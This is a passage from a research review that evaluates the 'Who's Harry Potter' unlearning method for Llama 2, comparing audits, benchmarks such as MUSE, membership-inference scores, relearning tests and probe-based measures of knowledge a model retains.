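Two later studies tested Min-K% Prob as a measure of unlearning. Both used a small Llama model and a benchmark about invented authors, which avoids the problem of web pages about famous books. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models trained on the facts to be forgotten with 30 trained without them. Min-K% Prob separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.93. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) reported an AUC of 0.907 in a similar test.

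These results are compatible with the near-chance results on the Pile because the tasks differ. Duan and colleagues classified single texts from pretraining. The two later studies gave each model one score based on a whole set of examples it had learned through fine-tuning. The audit's flags are closer to Duan and colleagues' harder task, since each flag depends on a single passage or question.

Both studies also tested whether models that score well on unlearning have really forgotten. A model that has forgotten something should relearn it no faster than a model that never knew it. Dorna and colleagues took models that counted as unlearned under each measure, retrained them on the forgotten facts and compared their recovery with that of a model that had never seen the facts. A measure scores 1 if the unlearned models recover no faster, and less if they do. Min-K% Prob scored 0.57 in this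 test and 0.532 in Lee and colleagues' test, which used a revised formula. So a model can appear to have forgotten under Min-K% Prob but keep enough to recover the knowledge quickly.

The studies got different results from a second check, in which the model's weights are stored less precisely. This shouldn't bring back any knowledge, so the Min-K% Prob score should stay about the same. Dorna and colleagues rated the score's stability at 0.48, and Lee and colleagues rated it at 0.923. The revised formula explains only part of the gap, because a change in the score that is rated 0.48 under the old formula would be rated about 0.65 under the revised one.

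Lee and colleagues had better results from looking inside the model. They copy the unlearned model's activations, layer by layer, into a model that retains the facts, and measure how much worse its predictions become. If they barely get worse, the copied activations still carry the knowledge. This method distinguished trained from untrained models with an AUC of 0.971 and scored 0.900 on relearning. However, it needs a reference model to set the standard for complete forgetting, so applying it to the "Who's Harry Potter" model would first require training a Llama 2 without the books.

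The relearning results matter most for the roughly 800 passages and 900 questions that the audit did not flag. A large fall in the score may mean only that the model no longer outputs information it still contains, so these items can't count as successful unlearning.

### What the auditors could reply

Doubts about the score matter less because Shi and colleagues used it only to choose which passages to test. Even if the flags were no better than random, the unlearned model would still have named Aragog, and a poor choice of passages would only have caused the auditors to miss failures. They also didn't need a reference model to show that some knowledge of the series remained, because one correct answer that the model could not have guessed is enough.

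This reply defends the auditors' conclusion that knowledge about Harry Potter was "not completely erased". Eldan and Russinovich had already conceded this by reporting leaks of their own, and a few surviving facts are compatible with Microsoft's claim that "(almost) all knowledge" was gone. The reply doesn't help with the stronger claim that text from the novels remained, because it leaves the outputs as the only evidence. The auditors would have needed to ask about details that readers of the books know and web pages rarely mention to trace an answer to the novels, but the published questions are mostly about famous spells and creatures.

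## Do other tests of the model and its method agree?

The audit lacked results from the original model. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) supplied them a few months later in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They gave the original and unlearned models the same tasks and found a large difference in completing sentences about Harry Potter, but very little in answering questions.

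### Completions and trivia

Lynch and colleagues scored the completions with Familiarity, Eldan and Russinovich's own measure. The unlearned model's score was 0.09, 77% below the original model's. Eldan and Russinovich had reported a steeper fall, from 0.290 to 0.007.

Grading may explain part of the gap. Eldan and Russinovich checked the final completions by hand, while Lynch and colleagues describe only automatic grading by GPT-4. The grading instructions can produce many false alarms. When To and Le (2025) tried them with a smaller OpenAI model in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, only 28% of the answers it marked as revealing knowledge of the series really did.

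Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions, which the models answered either in a sentence or by choosing between two options. The unlearned model did better than the original on the sentence answers and only a little worse on the choices. The forgetting procedure is unlikely to have improved its knowledge, so the better score probably reflects noise or a change in the style of its answers. This result makes the audit's low score harder to interpret. In the audit, the unlearned model's answers had an average overlap of only about 0.11 with GPT-4's, but the original model might have done no better.

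### Why Familiarity favours this method

A high Familiarity score requires names or details unique to the series. The fine-tuning taught the model to replace those words, so the score measures the behavior that the training changed. A question with two options avoids this problem because the model only has to reply "A" or "B". It can identify Harry's owl as Hedwig without writing the name.

Lynch and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain the sentence answers, where the model does have to write "Hedwig". The form of the task may matter too. The fine-tuning used the novels and synthetic texts about them, so it may have changed how the model continues a story more than how it answers a direct question.

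Each two-option question comes in an easy and a hard version, with different wrong answers. For Harry's owl, the easy wrong answer is Garfield and the hard one is Errol, another owl in the series. A model can reject Garfield just by knowing he is a cartoon cat, so equal scores on the easy questions are weak evidence that knowledge of the books survived.

The same doubt applies to the tests of the models' internal activations, the numbers each layer computes before the model produces a token. Lynch and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the right option from these activations. The probes did about equally well for both models on easy questions. On hard questions, they did somewhat worse for the unlearned model, but still better than the original model's own replies.

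Some of that advantage may come from training the probes on labelled answers, which can teach them patterns in how GPT-4 wrote the questions. Probes trained without labels barely matched the models' own replies on the hard questions.

### Real forgetting and collateral damage

The unlearned model scored below the original in every comparison of Familiarity, even with prompts in Spanish and Russian, where the original also did poorly. Instructing the original model to feign ignorance of Harry Potter lowered its score, but less than the fine-tuning did.

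Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the first three books brought the unlearned model's Familiarity close to the original's. Some of this increase may be new learning, since the sentences contain answers to some of the test prompts. The same fine-tuning on a model that had never trained on the books would have shown how much of the increase was new learning.

The unlearned model also lost Familiarity with related topics, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. A model retrained without the novels would still contain information about the films. This loss is damage by Eldan and Russinovich's stated aim, but it would count as success under Microsoft's broader claim to have removed almost all knowledge of the series.

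### An informal trial

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) ran the unlearned model on a home computer and counted the results of ten prompts. Two responses mentioned Harry Potter by name. Two others came close, with a "Harry Harris" series and a video-game villain called "Voldemar Grunther". One response correctly defined "muggle" as a non-magical person but credited the books to Terry Pratchett, the same kind of error the audit had found.

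The model's recall also depended on whether it was asked for a word or for the word's meaning. Eldan and Russinovich found that it still produced "Mudblood" when they asked for the wizarding insult. Shostack asked three times what the word meant, and the model never linked it to Harry Potter. One answer described a magical creature and another a character in the game *Final Fantasy XIV*.

The trial is enough to refute the claim in Eldan and Russinovich's abstract that they "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". It can't show how often the model fails, because Shostack chose the prompts himself, set no rule for what counted as a near miss and didn't run the prompts on the original model. Chance also affected the results, since the same question about muggles produced "Harry Harris" the first time and Harry Potter the second.

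### MUSE: a test with a reference model

Four of the auditors, including Weijia Shi, later helped build *MUSE*, a benchmark that has the reference model their audit lacked. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) started from ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data did not include the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned one version on the novels and on articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki, and a second on the wiki articles alone. The second version is the reference model, which could learn about the series from the wiki but not from the novels.

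Three of the benchmark's measures concern forgetting:

- **Verbatim text:** the model continues a passage from the novels, and ROUGE-L F1, which measures word overlap, compares the result with the book.
- **Knowledge:** the model answers questions about the novels, and the same score compares its answers with the correct ones.
- **Privacy leakage:** Min-K% Prob tests whether someone could tell that the novels had been in the training data.

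The leakage score compares two AUCs:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference model) / AUC of reference model

Each AUC measures how well Min-K% Prob separates passages that the model should have forgotten from passages that it never trained on. Lee, Huang and colleagues reverse the usual direction and define the AUC as the probability that a random unseen passage gets a higher Min-K% Prob than a random passage from the text to be forgotten. It is near 0 for a model that clearly remembers the text and about 0.5 when the two kinds of passage get similar scores.

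Both too little and too much unlearning can reveal that a model trained on the novels. If the novels still look more familiar to the model than comparable unseen text, it probably trained on them. If they look much less familiar, someone probably suppressed them after the model had trained on them. PrivLeak is negative in the first case and positive in the second, and Lee, Huang and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%. The original audit could detect only too little unlearning, because it treated any large fall in the score as success.

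| Test on the books | Trained on novels and wiki | After the "Who's Harry Potter" method | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | 99.8 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Knowledge of the novels | 59.4 | 55.7 | 28.9 |
| PrivLeak | −57.5% | 56.5% | 0% |
| Knowledge of the wiki, which should remain | 66.9 | 63.6 | 74.5 |

The method removed about 96% of the verbatim score that came from training on the novels (81.8 of 85.5 points), but only 12% of the knowledge score (3.7 of 30.5 points). Similarly, Lynch and colleagues found that the released model's completions had changed much more than its answers. The method also overshot on leakage. If the reference model's AUC were 0.5, unlearning would have moved the AUC from 0.21 to 0.78.

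Even the reference model scored 28.9 on questions about novels it had never read. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) argues that unlearning should guarantee limits on what a model outputs instead of trying to match a retrained model, because retrained models can still produce unwanted content.

The benchmark's result applies only loosely to the released model, because Lee, Huang and colleagues tested a reduced form of the method. They used no dictionary and did not fine-tune the model on generic labels. Instead, they adjusted its probabilities as it generated text:

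p_unlearned = p_trained − α · (p_reinforced − p_trained)

This resembles the reinforced-model half of Eldan and Russinovich's method, which barely changed the Familiarity score on its own. Including the other half might have removed more knowledge. The outcome also varied with the data and α. On a set of news articles, with α at 4 instead of the 256 used for the books, the knowledge score fell to 21.2, below the reference model's 33.1. But the score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 55.2 to 28.3.

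Lee, Huang and colleagues also started from a different model, one they had trained on the novels until it could recite them almost perfectly. The original model could probably recite very little of them, so the fall in verbatim text is weak evidence about the released model.

### The method on other models

To and Le applied the method to four models and counted how often each gave a correct reference to the series that wasn't in the prompt. With ordinary prompts, the rate for Llama 2 7B fell from 32.7% to zero. It fell from 69.7% to 15.5% for the larger Llama 2 13B, and from 54.6% to 22.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 2 7B, the model Eldan and Russinovich chose, may therefore have been easy to change.

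Adversarial prompts raised the rate for all four unlearned models, to 8.4% for Llama 2 7B and 67.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. To and Le conclude that the method may conceal knowledge instead of removing it. They do not report rates under adversarial prompting for the models before unlearning or for a reference model, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the prompts themselves.

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) also covers four models and reports that Eldan and Russinovich's method suppressed Harry Potter knowledge by 18 to 27 percentage points. A version of reversed training, with a penalty to protect other abilities, suppressed it by 34 to 42 points. Eldan and Russinovich warned that non-fiction might be harder to forget. The study also tested knowledge about politicians, which their method suppressed by 29 points in Llama 2 7B but by only 5 in Llama 2 13B.

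Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, re-created the method on Llama 2 7B. They found that further training on related text could bring back a character's name even though that text never mentioned it. This avoids the main weakness of Lynch and colleagues' fine-tuning test, in which the new text could have taught the model the answers directly. The name was harder to recover after longer unlearning. Hu and colleagues also report recovering word-for-word text from a Harry Potter novel, but they had first trained that model to memorize an excerpt and then used other unlearning methods, so this result is weak evidence about the released model.

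### Measuring what remains inside

Later audits have looked for information that a model retains but doesn't output. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, train probes on the activations of a model before and after unlearning, to predict whether a text belongs to the data to be forgotten. They then divide the information in the original model's activations into two parts:

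information in the original = information removed + information shared with the unlearned model

The shared part is the residual knowledge, measured in bits. A yes-or-no label like this one carries at most one bit. On a benchmark about invented authors, a Llama model retained 0.41 bits after reversed training and 0.08 bits after the best of the five methods tested, while a model retrained without the data had 0.002 bits. This near-zero result suggests that the probes detected traces of training, not just a difference in subject matter.

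The exact values call for caution. The original model is the same for every method, so the removed and shared parts should add up to the same total. The published values add up to 0.63 bits for reversed training and 0.89 bits for the best method.

Goel and colleagues also compared their measure, residual knowledge, with Min-K%++, a later version of Min-K% Prob. In all three model families tested, residual knowledge better predicted how easily others could reverse the unlearning. This agrees with earlier evidence that token probabilities can miss information a model still holds. The researchers didn't test the "Who's Harry Potter" method, but others could apply their measure to the original and unlearned models.

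### How later papers cite the audit

In a table of earlier evaluations, Lynch and colleagues credit the audit with a basic test of forgetting, a test that uses context in the prompt to extract knowledge, and a question-answering task. All three fit what Shi and colleagues did with their story prompts and questions.

Lynch and colleagues also cite the audit's paper among techniques that "have revealed knowledge from pretraining data that threatens privacy or fair use". That description is too strong for the audit, whose published outputs contain no copied passage, but the citation may refer to the paper's separate work on detecting copyrighted books in training data.

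In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues cite the paper as the source of Min-K% Prob. Their review of earlier unlearning evaluations leaves out the audit, although four of them had worked on it. Lynch and colleagues compared the unlearned model with the original, but the review describes them as finding that Familiarity remained higher than in a retrained model.
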